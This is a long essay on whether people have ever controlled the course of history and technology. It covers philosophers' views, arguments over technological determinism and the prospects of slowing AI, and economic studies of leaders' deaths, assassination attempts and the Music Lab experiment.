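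Rulers don't draw lots, but some of them die by accident or illness at moments that have nothing to do with politics, and economists have used such deaths to measure leaders' effects. Historians can also record orders before anyone knows the outcome, including the ones that fail. The three views lead one to expect different things:

| View | After a leader's accidental death | In a full record of orders |
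|---|---|---|
| Carlyle | The country may take a lastingly different course | Great leaders succeed even when most people were heading elsewhere |
| Spencer | Policy may change, but long-run trends resume | Orders succeed where society already has the means and habits they need |
| Tolstoy | Little changes beyond the name of the person giving orders | Orders succeed only when they match what people were about to do anyway |

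All three could be partly right. A leader might have a large effect on whether a war begins and almost none on whether a country industrialises.

### Popper on predicting the future

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that any theory claiming to foresee the course of history was bound to fail, whether its main actors were heroes or classes. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argues as follows:

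1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history, insofar as it depends on new knowledge.

Popper supports the second premise with a logical argument. If a scientist could work out today exactly what she will discover tomorrow, she would already know it today, and it would not be tomorrow's discovery. If the calculation takes her until tomorrow, she hasn't predicted anything. Popper held that this applies equally to calculating machines and to societies of scientists who try to predict one another's results.

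Popper's argument is convincing about the content of discoveries, but people can sometimes predict their pace or their effects. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He was roughly right, although he could not have described all the inventions that made this growth possible. Some of the future also depends little on new knowledge. The people who will be seventy in thirty years are already forty, so a government can estimate how many pensions it will have to pay. Popper accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, but he rejected prophecies about history as a whole.

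His argument also doesn't show that nobody can steer. A driver on an unfamiliar road doesn't know what is round the next bend, but she can slow down and turn the wheel when she sees it. Popper recommended that governments work similarly, through what he called piecemeal social engineering, in which they make small changes, compare the results with what they expected, and correct mistakes. If a government changes ten laws at once and harvests fall, it will struggle to tell which law was responsible. It may also have committed too much to the plan to admit that it failed.

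Some reforms can't be made in small steps, however. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight in September 1967, because switching in stages would have been dangerous. Small reforms can also become hard to reverse, because the people who benefit from a subsidy will vote to keep it. And even if each reform works and a government has a good deal of control over it for a few years, a century of reforms may lead to a society that nobody chose.

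### If it was inevitable, is anyone to blame?

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, argued in *Historical Inevitability* (1954) that theories of inevitability would undermine moral judgement. If forces beyond people's control determined everything they did, it would make no more sense to blame a tyrant than to blame an earthquake. Historians who believe in such forces still write of cruelty, courage and betrayal, and Berlin thought they had not faced what their theory implied. He claimed that hardly anyone thinks or talks as if such theories were true, but not that this proved them false.

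His objection is weaker against the claim that an *outcome* was inevitable. Suppose ten soldiers shoot a prisoner who would have died even if any one of them had refused. Each soldier who fired is still responsible for firing. Tolstoy, who thought individuals had little power over events, compared phrases about the glory of France to the broom on the front of a locomotive, because they clear moral responsibility out of the way for the people taking part.

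Berlin's argument is stronger if each soldier's *choice* was inevitable too. Many philosophers reply that a person can be responsible even then, if he acted on his own reasons and would have acted differently had he wanted to. Berlin knew this answer and rejected it, because what the person wanted would also be inevitable. This disagreement is about what responsibility requires, so no discovery about Napoleon's campaigns could settle it.

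### The claims that evidence can test

If providence and the cunning of reason are compatible with every possible outcome, no evidence can count against them. Evidence can't refute the logical core of Popper's argument either, but it can show how much of history depends on new knowledge.

Several of the other claims are empirical. Hegel's history of freedom would be in doubt if the idea that everyone is free turned out to be common in the societies he placed at the beginning. Engels would be wrong about the long run if countries with similar economies kept very different politics for centuries, although testing this requires specifying how long the long run is. Spencer's claim about preparation predicts that inventions cluster where the necessary tools and ideas already exist, and recent writers on technology and competition have made similar arguments. Popper's advice implies that small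 reforms do less harm than sweeping ones when they go wrong, and that governments repair them sooner. Carlyle, Spencer and Tolstoy disagree about how much changes when one leader replaces another, which can be measured.

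## Did anyone choose farming, states or new technologies?

Twelve thousand years ago practically everyone lived by hunting, fishing and gathering, and today almost nobody does. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel uses this change to argue that, in a fairly strong sense, humanity has never controlled its own future. No one decided that settled farming would displace foraging, that states would grow more complex, or that slavery and disease would become common. He thinks nobody meaningfully chose the modern world either, or understood much of it as it developed.

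His general claim is that no generation can choose the future as long as groups compete strongly or their ways of life drift at random. Competition can spread a way of life that most people reject. Suppose a region has a hundred foraging bands of equal size, and one of them takes up farming. Farming feeds more people per acre, so the farmers' numbers grow half a per cent a year faster than the foragers'. After about 920 years the farmers make up half the population, and after another 920 they make up 99 per cent. This happens even if no other band ever takes up farming and the farmers are no happier or healthier than the foragers.

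The other ninety-nine bands had a good deal of control over how they lived but almost none over what their region would look like two thousand years later, because farmers would have filled it whichever way of life the bands preferred.

Customs can drift without any winner, as pronunciation does, through many small steps that nobody sees as a decision about the whole. Garfinkel thinks drift has mattered less than technological and economic change. He guesses that without those changes, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from the average society of 10,000 BC as it did. One reader objected that India has had far more vegetarians than southern China for centuries, despite a similar climate and crops. Garfinkel accepted that such differences matter and can last more than a thousand years, but he expects technology to outweigh them over longer periods.

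If humanity never had control, it is unclear what people fear when they say that AI could make us lose it. Garfinkel suggests three clearer worries:

- Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings. In the film *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in a simulation, humans may have no less say over the distant future than foragers did, but they have far less over their own lives.
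- People might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity might miss a rare chance to take control by coordinating strongly and then locking some things in. This would be a loss only if the people who took control chose something better than what would have happened anyway.

All three things could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. Garfinkel compares the missed chance to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which failed because of politics, not the bomb's design.

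His history establishes that nobody decided on farming or states, but not whether people who tried to prevent them would have failed. Answering that requires explaining what would have stopped those people.

### Through the open door

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has proposed such an account. He was defending a form of technological determinism, the view that the available technology largely fixes what a society becomes and that technologies arrive in an order nobody chooses. Opponents of this view like to say that a technology only opens a door. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, Dafoe agreed, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". His mechanism has four steps:

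1. A new technology makes a new way of living, producing or fighting possible, and every group is free to ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that makes it richer or stronger.
3. That group can now outbid or defeat the others.
4. The others adopt the technology too, or they lose resources to groups that have it.

Most groups adopt new technology before anyone attacks them. Dafoe compares this to aircraft design, where engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel rather than build a plane, watch it crash and build another. Rulers and firms similarly imagine what would happen if they fell behind, and change course in time.

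This helps to explain why historians who study inventions closely tend to reject determinism. In the records of a particular workshop or ministry, they find people with ideas and interests making decisions, and the bicycle, for example, could well have looked different. Dafoe compares these historians to scientists who study waves by watching the wind and throwing stones into the water. Wind and stones do make waves, but they don't explain the tides, and someone who noticed that high water follows the Moon would be right even before she could say why.

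Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought gunmaking under central control and had little to do with the outside world. Smiths went on making matchlocks, which farmers used to keep wild boar off their crops, so Dafoe overstates the loss when he says that Japan lost the technology of firearms altogether. But Japanese guns changed little for two centuries, while European ones improved a great deal. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, demanded that Japan open to trade, and promised to come back with more ships. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen. The new Meiji government sent people abroad to learn Western industry, and the samurai soon lost their privileges.

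Before 1853 the shoguns had a good deal of control over which weapons Japan possessed. Afterwards Japanese leaders could still decide how to modernise, but Japan would probably have lost its independence if they had kept the country closed.

Qing China faced similar threats, but comparable reforms came decades later. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Meiji Japan succeeded in modernising its state when Qing China failed. Either outcome is possible under Dafoe's mechanism, which predicts only that groups adopt or lose. Predicting which a particular country will do also requires knowing about its government and its leaders' beliefs.

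The mechanism works only when a technology gives a large advantage fairly soon, rivals can reach one another, and no authority or agreement restrains them. Japan could ignore Western guns for so long partly because it is a group of islands. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has weakened in modern times, and fear of a French invasion, for example, does not shape British housing policy.

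His British example is less convincing than his Japanese one. Following the historian Thomas Hughes, he says that Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government, until the cost became excessive around the Second World War and it adopted a national grid. But Parliament set up a board to build the grid in 1926, in peacetime. Shortages in the First World War had strengthened the case for it, but so had the wish for cheaper electricity.

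### Do threats speed up adoption?

One country's history can't show how strong the competitive pressure usually is. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested for this pressure using data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two centuries.

They start from the fact that new technology hurts people who have invested in the old kind, and these people lobby governments to block it. In their model a government chooses how much to support a technology, a number *s* between 0 and 1, so as to maximise

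3*V*(*s*; *τ*) + *g_f*(*s*) + *g_c*(*s*).

Here *g_f* is what established firms get from the technology, which falls as support rises, and *g_c* is what consumers get, which rises with support. *V* is how well the country can expect to do in disputes with other countries. It counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. The competitiveness of the international system, *τ*, is the probability of a dispute divided by how widely countries differ in strength. If countries differ enormously, most possible opponents are far weaker or far stronger, so a little extra technology would seldom change the result. It would often change the result between closely matched countries, so even established firms have less reason to resist the technology there.

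The model therefore predicts that countries adopt technology faster when power is spread more evenly among them. Milner and Solstad measured the concentration of power each year using states' shares of resources such as population, steel production and military spending. At the average level of concentration, use of a technology per person grew by 4.26 per cent a year. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, use grew by 5.6 per cent a year, about 31 per cent faster. Changes in concentration also tended to come before changes in adoption.

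This is good evidence that competition matters, but there is only one international system, so the tens of thousands of observations all depend on the same changes in it over less than two hundred years. Power also became more concentrated after the largest wars, and those wars disrupted economies in many other ways. The study measures how quickly countries adopt technologies, not whether they could permanently refuse them. At average levels of competition, adoption was already growing by more than 4 per cent a year.

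### Has cultural evolution stopped working?

The economist Robin Hanson agrees that competition produced what people like to credit to human foresight, but he thinks it was mostly good for us and is now failing. In *Our Big Oops* he compares humanity to a car that stays on the road only if the driver sees well enough and reacts fast enough for its speed. Cultural evolution, in which groups copy habits and the less successful groups disappear, kept us on the road. The faster circumstances change and customs drift, the more variety among cultures and the stronger selection it needs.

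Hanson argues that these conditions held three hundred years ago. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed slowly, and war, famine and disease often destroyed the ones that went wrong. Since then, most have merged into a few hundred national cultures, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. The economy now doubles in less than twenty years, activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival, and cultures hardly ever die.

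He exempts technology and business methods, because a firm can try something new by itself and go bankrupt if it fails. He worries about norms that people can't easily change alone, such as when to marry and how many children to have. He sees low fertility as the clearest sign of trouble, and expects population to fall, innovation to stop and insular religious groups to become dominant. If the Amish, who number about 400,000 today, kept doubling every twenty years, there would be more than eight billion of them in under three centuries. But such a long projection assumes that nothing will interrupt the trend, such as a shortage of farmland.

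*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with Hanson, finds the prediction about innovation the weakest part of his case. It quotes the cultural evolution scholars Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who think universities and other specialised institutions have made progress depend much less on population than it did when ideas spread informally between villages. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. The economic model Hanson relies on links innovation to population, but its author, Charles Jones, says its results are not a forecast.

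Hanson uses "adaptive" to mean good at lasting and spreading. A village that enslaved its neighbours may have been adaptive, so even if selection has weakened as much as he says, we are better off without some of what we have lost. Selection also wasn't a kind of control, because the results didn't depend on what anyone wanted. Hanson's preferred remedy, in *the end of culture*, is for people to start steering culture deliberately.

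### Is the future already written?

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who run a company that aims to automate all work, Mechanize, take determinism much further than Dafoe does. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They argue that we will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever we choose now.

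Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that more than one person made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science and that single ones need explaining. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

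Hall and Héroult's simultaneous discovery is strong evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But both men lived in industrial societies that shared a scientific literature and had dynamos to supply the current, so their discovery shows little about what would have happened in a society that was looking for something else.

For that we need societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europeans for more than ten thousand years. Yet both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency, monarchs, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues, who make this comparison, conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

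In his reply, *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago compares their view to John Calvin's doctrine of predestination and uses the wheel as his counterexample. Mesoamericans had no carts, even though they put wheels on toys and the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago rejects this because porters could have pushed handcarts, and because the Incas had llamas but put loads on their backs instead. He also mentions that the Greeks built a geared astronomical computer that nobody matched for well over a thousand years, and that large parts of the world never developed states of their own.

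Barnett and colleagues could answer that wheels eventually reached Mexico. Drago objects that if a technology may take any length of time to appear, nothing could count against the theory. Spaniards also brought the carts, so their arrival doesn't show that the Aztecs would have built them. The case fits Dafoe's mechanism better than it fits the stream, because none of the Aztecs' neighbours had carts and so nobody lost a war or a market for lack of them.

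The third part of the argument is about failed bans. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but didn't stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but people smuggled the designs out. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip that would let the government read messages, but these efforts collapsed within five years.

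These restrictions failed if the aim was to stop the technology for good. But Spain and Italy, where censors were especially active, stayed Catholic. The list also leaves out restrictions that lasted longer. China kept silk production from spreading westwards for centuries, although foreigners would have paid a fortune for the secret.

Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim to technologies that quickly give an overwhelming advantage, in response to apparent exceptions. Drago says this makes it unfalsifiable too, because they can dismiss as unimportant any technology that people held back. That danger is real, but someone could avoid it by estimating how much of an advantage each of fifty technologies would give, without yet knowing what became of them, and then checking whether the most advantageous ones all went ahead.

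Jan Kulveit, whose paper on gradual disempowerment prompted Cowen's question, thinks they treat humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent. A civilisation that could act on its intentions could choose its route through the possible technologies, and he believes humanity is gaining more of this agency. He also suspects that people who have staked their careers on automation are motivated not to see a choice. Even if he is right, their motives don't affect whether Hall and Héroult made the same discovery. His point about coordination is more important, because the mechanism depends on rivals who can't hold one another to an agreement, but he would need more evidence to show a trend towards better coordination.

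*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the determinist argument, accepts much of it. It agrees that crops and tools shape societies a great deal, for instance that farming with ploughs, which rewards physical strength, made societies more patriarchal than farming with hoes. But it argues that even a likely outcome can be held off for a long time, just as a good deal of the world's water stays in lakes and glaciers, where some ice has been frozen for over a million years. It also argues that how an outcome comes about matters, even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was probably always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions had to leave their homes.

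### People who chose otherwise

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that people in the distant past chose their social arrangements far more deliberately than most accounts suggest. In the Fertile Crescent, about three thousand years passed between the first cultivation of wild cereals and the full domestication of crops. Domestication might have taken as little as a few decades if people had pursued it. Graeber and Wengrow infer that many communities grew some food but avoided depending on farming. The people who built Stonehenge had given up growing cereals and gone back to gathering hazelnuts, but kept their cattle and pigs.

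Graeber and Wengrow also describe societies that changed their politics with the seasons. On the Great Plains, nations such as the Cheyenne and Lakota gave some of their members the power to whip or imprison people during the buffalo hunt, and took it away afterwards. Foragers in northern California mostly kept no slaves, though peoples further up the Pacific coast held many. Graeber and Wengrow attribute this difference to the Californians' conscious rejection of their neighbours' way of life.

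The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah objected in the *New York Review of Books* that the book sometimes treats a lack of evidence for rulers in early cities as evidence that there were none. The historian Walter Scheidel argued that it neglects the material conditions that explain why farming and then states eventually came to dominate so much of the world.

Much of this disagreement is about time span. If Graeber and Wengrow are right, people had substantial control over how they got their food for about a hundred generations, and Garfinkel's claim that nobody chose farming is too simple for that period. Scheidel can still be right about the ten thousand years as a whole, because a village that chose not to depend on farming couldn't control what happened once another village had ten times as many people.

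The abolition of slavery is harder for a determinist to explain, because it reversed something Garfinkel lists among the unchosen results of competition. Many farming societies had slavery, and in the eighteenth century it was legal in most of the world. Today it is legal almost nowhere, although tens of millions of people still do forced labour.

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean plantations were declining. If he was right, abolition would be another case of people doing what economic pressure already favoured. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave system was still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic trade cost nearly 2 per cent of its national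 income a year for about sixty years. Enslaved people also helped force abolition, most dramatically in Saint-Domingue, where their revolt led to Haiti's independence in 1804.

Drescher's evidence makes it hard to say that Britain simply followed its interests. But Britain also had the world's strongest navy, so it could afford an expensive moral policy and could compel weaker states to stop trading. A small kingdom that gave up slaves in 1700 while its neighbours kept raiding for them might not have survived. Abolition shows that people can deliberately end a profitable institution across most of the world within about a century, at least when a dominant power supports them.

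### Delaying, shaping and forgoing

People who argue over whether anyone can control technology often conflate three aims. Delaying a technology changes when it arrives. Shaping it changes its form, its uses, or what people develop alongside it. Forgoing it means never developing or using it.

| Case | What people did | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Japan | Restricted production and foreign contact | A delay of about two centuries in adopting better guns |
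| Strong encryption in the United States | Limited exports, promoted a chip with government access | A short delay |
| Solar power | Subsidised it before it could compete | Shaped the energy supply |
| Nuclear weapons | Limited their spread and number | Shaped, and forgone by most states |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Regulated it heavily | Delayed and reduced, but not forgone |
| Human cloning | Banned it in many countries | Forgone for one generation |

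Barnett and colleagues concede that delay and regulation may be possible, and deny only that we can forgo a transformative technology. They discount nuclear power as a counterexample because coal, gas and other fuels can do the same job for nearly the same price. This is reasonable, but people can also create substitutes on purpose. Drago points out that solar and wind power couldn't compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had supported them through years of losses. Solar electricity became about 90 per cent cheaper during the 2010s, which has made coal much easier to give up. Even if cheap solar power was coming anyway, as a determinist might say, a thirty-year difference in when it arrived would greatly change how much carbon dioxide was emitted.

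They discount cloning because it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They are right that the delay makes the ban easy to keep. A country that cloned its best physicist would have to wait twenty years for the clone to grow up, and the clone might not become a physicist.

Nuclear weapons are only partly an example of a technology too powerful to resist, because most countries have forgone them even though humanity as a whole has not. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do. Many states that could have built the bomb decided not to, often because an ally with nuclear weapons protected them. The world has roughly a fifth as many warheads as at the peak in the 1980s, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

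Even a temporary delay can be valuable. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) sets out a model in which people learn about a dangerous technology both by using it and by waiting. Using it is risky because they can't undo it, while waiting postpones the benefits. Restraint now lets them stop later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous.

An example with invented numbers shows why this option can be worth a lot. Suppose a technology has an 80 per cent chance of doing good worth 100 and a 20 per cent chance of doing permanent harm worth 300. Adopting it at once has an expected value of 80 − 60 = 20. If waiting forfeits a tenth of the benefits but reveals which kind of technology it is, people adopt it only if it is safe, and the expected value rises to 0.8 × 90 = 72. If waiting teaches them nothing, they face the same gamble later and have lost some time. According to the same paper, the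 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now looks premature, because further scaling has taught us a lot about AI's benefits and dangers without causing significant harm.

Shaping the order of inventions is often harder than it looks. Dafoe gives the example of the seatbelt, which people could have invented before the car and had ready. But changing the order requires finding two workable paths and predicting where each will lead. If it were easy to see which technology will work next, investors would already be funding it. Dafoe still thinks the idea is important, and describes the whole field of AI safety as an attempt to shape that order.

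### Slowing AI in 2026

AI meets most of the conditions for Dafoe's mechanism. It could soon bring large advantages, the companies and countries developing it compete directly, and no authority has power over all of them. Barnett and colleagues expect any nation that refuses AI to fall far behind. They also doubt that we can choose AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them. A person has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

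Drago thinks tools that help people could stay competitive for a long time, because they have many more potential customers and would improve with use, as solar panels did. In 2025 he supported this view by citing the unreliability of AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps. That point quickly became outdated, and by late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also asks why Mechanize needs to recruit engineers for something inevitable. This objection fails, since the company claims only that the outcome is inevitable and openly wants to reach it sooner.

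A majority of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and leaders of several of the largest AI companies have publicly supported slowing down. The companies have still kept releasing stronger models.

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, so it has reason to slow down only if they will too. But antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually hurt customers. AI companies that agreed to slow down together could therefore face lawsuits, even if they did it for safety.

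Antitrust law is more of an obstacle to a private agreement to slow down than to a slowdown itself. Congress could pass a law that limited every company in the country, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Competition with other countries would remain, and is probably the harder problem, since an American law doesn't bind a Chinese laboratory. Passing the law would also require legislators who think a slowdown is possible.

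*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that people from the industry often described AI as unstoppable. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told senators that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted regulation, also concluded that pausing AI or curbing its spread was unfeasible. If enough legislators believe this, it will come true even if it wasn't true at first. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) makes the related criticism that determinism understates how much institutions and interests affect a technology's path. The paper still finds determinism useful for identifying physical and other hard limits on what AI could become.

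Opinion polls and public statements are weak tests of control, because people can express a view without giving anything up for it. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast may still vote on the price of petrol, and an executive can safely support a slowdown that the law prevents her from arranging. If governments imposed a limit and it held for several years even though breaking it would have been very profitable, that would be strong evidence against Barnett and colleagues. If companies or rival states quickly got round it, that would support them. No government has seriously tried to enforce a slowdown, so the lack of one is much weaker evidence either way.

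## How much difference do leaders and plans make?

Countries often change leaders because something is going wrong. Voters remove governments in recessions, and coups are more common when growth is slow, so an economy that recovers under a new president might have recovered under the old one. To separate the effects of leaders from those of their circumstances, economists have looked for cases where chance decided whether the leader stayed.

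### When a leader dies by chance

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examines leaders who died in office in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. It includes deaths from illness and accidents but excludes assassinations, which may themselves be a sign of crisis. Heart disease was the most common cause of death, while the accidents included an Australian prime minister who drowned while skin-diving and a Sri Lankan prime minister who was thrown from a horse. For 57 of these deaths, there was enough data to compare average economic growth in the five years before and after.

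Some of the changes were large. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 per cent a year after he died in 1976. But growth often changes sharply even when no leader has died, so Jones and Olken had to show that it changed more around these deaths than chance would explain.

Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If leaders made no difference, the change from one five-year average to the next would have a variance of about 2 × 6² / 5 = 14.4. The actual variance was 31 per cent higher, or about 4.5 more. The leader who died and the successor each contribute half of that extra variance, about 2.25, and its square root gives a standard deviation of 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, which would make a country nearly 8 per cent richer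 after five years. This assumes that successive leaders are unrelated in quality. If good leaders tend to follow good ones, the true effect is larger.

The effect seemed to come from autocrats. Among the 29 autocrats who died, a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The result was especially strong for autocrats who ruled without political parties, though there were only nine of them. Growth didn't rise or fall on average after the deaths, since some successors did better and others worse.

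This is evidence against Tolstoy's view that leaders only seem to lead. It can't settle the dispute between Carlyle and Spencer over great men, because five years is too short to show whether a country eventually returns to its earlier path.

### How well has the result held up?

Part of the problem is that growth figures can differ greatly between versions of the same dataset. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2009) compared two versions of the Penn World Table, the dataset Jones and Olken had used. Equatorial Guinea's growth over about 25 years was the slowest of 40 African countries in the older version and the second fastest in the newer one. According to *Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings, 2017), when Johnson and his co-authors reran the test of leaders' deaths on the newer figures, they found that democratic leaders affected growth and autocrats did not.

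In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) warn that a leader's sudden death may disrupt a country whoever takes over, and that this disruption would look like an effect of leadership. Jones and Olken partly guarded against this by repeating their test without the first year or two after the death. Doing so weakened some of their results but not those for autocrats.

Berry and Fowler's method uses all leaders, not just those who died in office. They measure how closely growth lines up with leaders' terms, then shuffle the order of the leaders within each country many times, keeping the length of each term, and check whether the real order fits better than the shuffled ones. The shuffling matters because good and bad years come in runs, which can line up with leaders' terms by chance. In their data on American cities, randomly shuffled mayors still appear to explain 61 per cent of the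 variation in employment.

By this stricter test, national leaders still affect growth, and more so in autocracies. American governors affect crime and public finances but not overall prosperity, and Berry and Fowler found no evidence that mayors have a similar influence. They found little evidence that chief executives affect how well their firms do. Sports coaches had the largest effects.

Two quite different methods both indicate that national leaders matter for growth. The gap between autocrats and democrats is less certain because it depends on the version of the data.

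It is much harder to tell *which* leaders matter. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, adapted a method for rating schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Of 650 leaders, they could distinguish only about 45 from a leader with no effect on growth. They also found that growth during a leader's time in office is such a poor guide to the leader's effect that assuming all leaders are equally good would produce smaller errors. In their best estimates, a leader typically gets credit for only about a sixth of any unusual growth. People who praise a particular autocrat for his country's boom usually have much weaker evidence than they think.

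### Bullets that missed

Jones and Olken also used the luck involved in assassination attempts to study political change. In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off, because bad weather had stopped him from flying and he had a train to catch. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, and killed several bystanders. People try to kill leaders for political reasons, but whether they succeed depends largely on luck. Jones and Olken could therefore compare countries where the assassin succeeded with countries where the assassin failed.

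In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2007) found 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died. Before the attacks, the countries whose leaders died looked much like those whose leaders survived in how democratic they were, whether they were at war and how long the leader had ruled.

When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy within a year than when the autocrat survived an attempt. The difference was 19 points after ten years and much smaller after twenty. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect. Whether an attempt succeeded also made no difference to whether a new war began, but the data don't cover the 1914 assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, because he was the heir to a throne and not yet a ruler.

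These effects are large, and they contradict Disraeli's remark, after Lincoln's murder, that assassination had never changed the history of the world. But they measure the difference between successful and failed attempts. About three quarters of attempts fail, and failed attempts seem to make democracy slightly less likely, perhaps because the survivor cracks down on his opponents. The effects of success and failure roughly cancel out, so someone who tries to kill an autocrat to bring about democracy can't expect to move the country far in either direction.

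### Influence without control

All these studies measure how much difference a leader makes. They don't test whether it was the difference the leader wanted, so they measure influence rather than control.

Growth is an awkward measure of leaders' control, since nearly all of them want more of it. If wanting growth were enough to get it, growth would vary very little from one leader to another. The differences that Jones and Olken found probably have more to do with skill, mistakes and other priorities. Mao had enormous influence on China but far less control over its economy. In 1958 he launched the Great Leap Forward, partly to overtake Britain in steel production, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

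Easterly and Pennings estimate that General Raoul Cédras, who overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991, had the most clearly negative effect on growth of any leader they studied. He greatly reduced Haiti's growth, largely by provoking foreign sanctions that he can't have wanted and that crippled the economy.

Leaders may have more control over inflation. Jones and Olken found that it changed significantly after autocrats died, and a ruler who wants lower inflation can usually have less money printed. But the study's data show only that inflation changed, not that each successor got the rate he wanted.

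### The same songs, different hits

Chance also matters when there is no leader, as long as people copy one another. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same artificial market several times.

Researchers built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

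Different songs became hits in different worlds. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", a song that came 26th among the listeners who couldn't see anyone else's choices, but first in one world and 40th in another. When the site made popularity more prominent by listing the songs in order of downloads, success became more unequal and harder to predict. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

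A simple model shows how copying can do this. Suppose two equally good songs have one download each, and each newcomer picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After thousands of downloads, the first song's share is just as likely to be near 10 per cent as near 50 or 90, because copying makes the effects of chance early choices permanent. If the newcomers had tossed coins instead, its share after a thousand downloads would almost always be between 45 and 55 per cent. Real listeners also heard the music, which made the results less arbitrary.

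This limits what any expert can predict. A talent scout who knew everything about the songs and the average listener would not have known that "Lockdown" would be a hit, because the songs were the same in every world and the listeners differed only by chance.

It might still be possible to steer the result. In a later experiment with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the chart partway through, so the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs the false ranking came true, but some of the best songs recovered over time, and people downloaded less music overall. Whoever runs the chart can therefore strongly influence how well a middling song does for a while, but has less control over whether people keep ignoring a very good one. A band or record label that doesn't run the chart can only try to become popular early, which takes luck.

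### Why plans misfire

Governments have more power over people than a music website does, and their plans still go wrong. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), Robert Merton identified five reasons why actions have results that nobody expected:

- Ignorance. People often can't know enough to foresee the result, or finding out would take longer than they have.
- Error. They may misjudge the situation, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again.
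- Immediate interest. They may want the first result so badly that they don't consider the later ones.
- Basic values. They may feel that an action is simply right, and so not ask what it will lead to. Merton's example, from Max Weber, is the Protestant who works hard and lives simply out of duty and so becomes rich, which tempts him away from living simply.
- Self-defeating prediction. A public forecast can change what people do. Marx predicted that workers would become steadily poorer, and Merton thought that this helped to persuade workers to form unions, which slowed the process down.

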